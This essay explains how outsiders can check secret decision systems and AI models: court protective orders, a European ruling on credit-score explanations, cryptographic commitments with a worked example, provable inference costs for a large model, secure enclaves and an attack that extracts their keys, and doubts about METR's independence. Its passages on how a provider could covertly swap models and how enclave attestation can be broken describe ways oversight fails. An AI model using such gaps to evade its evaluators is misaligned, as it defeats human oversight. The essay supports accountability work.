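A judge can read secret material in private, as Jaffe planned to do with the New York police department's summary of software trials. This keeps the material from the public and the other side, but it also means the opposing lawyers can't point out mistakes in it, and few judges could find a mistake in source code themselves.

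In a court case, a protective order lets the other side's experts read confidential material but forbids them to share it. Software companies often use such orders in lawsuits, with the code kept on an offline computer in a locked room. In 2016 a federal judge in New York, Valerie Caproni, let a defence expert examine the code of a program that the city's forensic laboratory had written to analyse mixed DNA samples. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program discarded some data without notifying users. The laboratory said this made no important difference.

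The laboratory had used the program in about 1,350 cases, but the order prevented Adams from telling the other defendants what he had found. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, and the code became public. A better order would have protected the code while letting Adams report errors that might affect other people.

Europe's highest court has given regulators and judges a similar role in decisions about individuals. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the agency claimed this was a trade secret.

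In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over the algorithm wouldn't satisfy this right, because a complex formula isn't an intelligible explanation. The agency might satisfy it by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case. Austria could not adopt a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation.

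The ruling separates two questions that people often confuse when they argue about algorithms. A customer can learn why they were refused without receiving the model, and an official can check the claim of secrecy without publishing anything. But an explanation of one decision doesn't show whether the agency treats a whole district unfairly, because that requires comparing many decisions. Customers who pooled enough detailed explanations could also begin to copy the model.

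Legislative committees whose members may read classified information can examine a whole programme instead of one case, but they can't easily tell anyone about it. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted its surveillance law. He could not tell them what the interpretation was. It concerned the bulk collection of phone records, which continued until after Snowden's leaks. Wyden understood the programme and objected to it, so better technical advice would not have solved his problem. A committee might have more influence if it could publish its verdict and state how much of its evidence was secret, as METR can.

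### Proving that a rule was followed

Inspectors can be wrong, and people may not believe them even when they are right. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that organisations use cryptography to prove certain facts about a decision rule without revealing it. The main tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The organisation publishes a number that fixes its rule in advance, so it can't later claim to have used a different one.

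Suppose a tax office scores returns on two features and wants to hide their weights. Before the tax year begins, it chooses a random number r for each weight w and publishes the remainder after dividing

2^w × 3^r

by 23. Its weights are 3 and 1, and its random numbers are 5 and 2, so it calculates

2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, remainder 12

2¹ × 3² = 18, remainder 18

and publishes 12 and 18. Nobody can work out the first weight from the 12, because other pairs also produce it. A weight of 1 with a random number of 8 is one example.

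Later, a taxpayer files a return whose features have the values 2 and 1. The score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The office sends the taxpayer this score and the random numbers combined in the same way, 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12. The taxpayer then makes two calculations:

from the published numbers: 12² × 18 = 2,592, remainder 16

from the letter: 2⁷ × 3¹² = 68,024,448, remainder 16

The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the office had raised the score to 8, the second remainder would have been 9. With numbers this small, the office could search for another random number that would hide the change. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a number at that size.

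The taxpayer still learns that 2w₁ + w₂ = 7. A neighbour with different figures would have a second equation, and together they could solve for both weights. The office can prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could prove that the committed weights put the return above the audit threshold without revealing the score.

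A commitment also works for random choices. An office that audits some returns by lottery can commit to the starting number for its random number generator before anyone files, so no official can rerun the draw until a friend is not selected.

These methods prove that an office followed its rule, but not that the rule is good. An office could commit to weights that discriminate against immigrants and still prove that it calculated every score correctly. An inspector would still have to read the rule, but the commitment would then show that the office was using the version the inspector had approved.

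### What proofs cost for a large model

Running a language model takes a far longer calculation than a weighted sum, and the prover has to turn all of it into equations and show that they hold. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. An evaluator could use this to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested, rather than a cheaper or altered one.

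The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making a proof | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
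| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Computing power compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

No company would pay 72 times as much to answer every question, but it may not have to. If a checker picked one answer in a thousand after the provider had sent them all, the proofs would add about 7% to the computing bill. Suppose the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. The chance that 300 random checks would include at least one of them is

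1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it.

FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers proved the protocol's main properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Nobody has formally checked the program that generates FlashProve's proofs. An error in that program shouldn't make a false proof pass, because proofs are checked separately, but it might leak information about the weights.

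A secure enclave takes much less computation. It is a protected part of a chip that hides its contents from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A company could put its model inside, an evaluator could add private test questions, and only the results would leave the enclave. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of protection on Nvidia's H100 chip and found that it slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%.

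The disadvantage is that everyone has to trust the chip. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys behind such statements using equipment that costs less than $1,000. This is a particular problem here because the company under inspection usually owns the server. The evaluator could insist on using a third party's data centre, but would then have to trust the third party.

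### Who checks the inspectors?

Most of these arrangements require the public to trust someone it can't supervise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers.

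METR's published work partly answers doubts about its independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed from its other report. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have done neither. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work. It reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with the shortage of staff.

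None of this resolves the concern about power, because Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. An evaluator who knows this may soften a criticism without being asked to, and the temptation will be greatest when the findings are most serious. A law could fix part of the problem by giving inspectors a right of entry and barring companies from choosing them, but New York has just dropped its requirement for independent audits.

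Official inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. A regulator may hope for a job in the industry, and a government may have its own reasons for secrecy, as with its unpublished framework for reviewing new models. But public inspectors and private evaluators face different pressures, so a company would find it harder to capture both.

More inspectors also mean more places to steal secrets from. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It limits the damage from leaks by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Researchers who work on unreleased models refer to them by codenames, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A company could reduce the risk further by keeping its weights on its own premises and letting evaluators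 work there, as OpenAI does, but the evaluators then depend on the company for computers as well as access.
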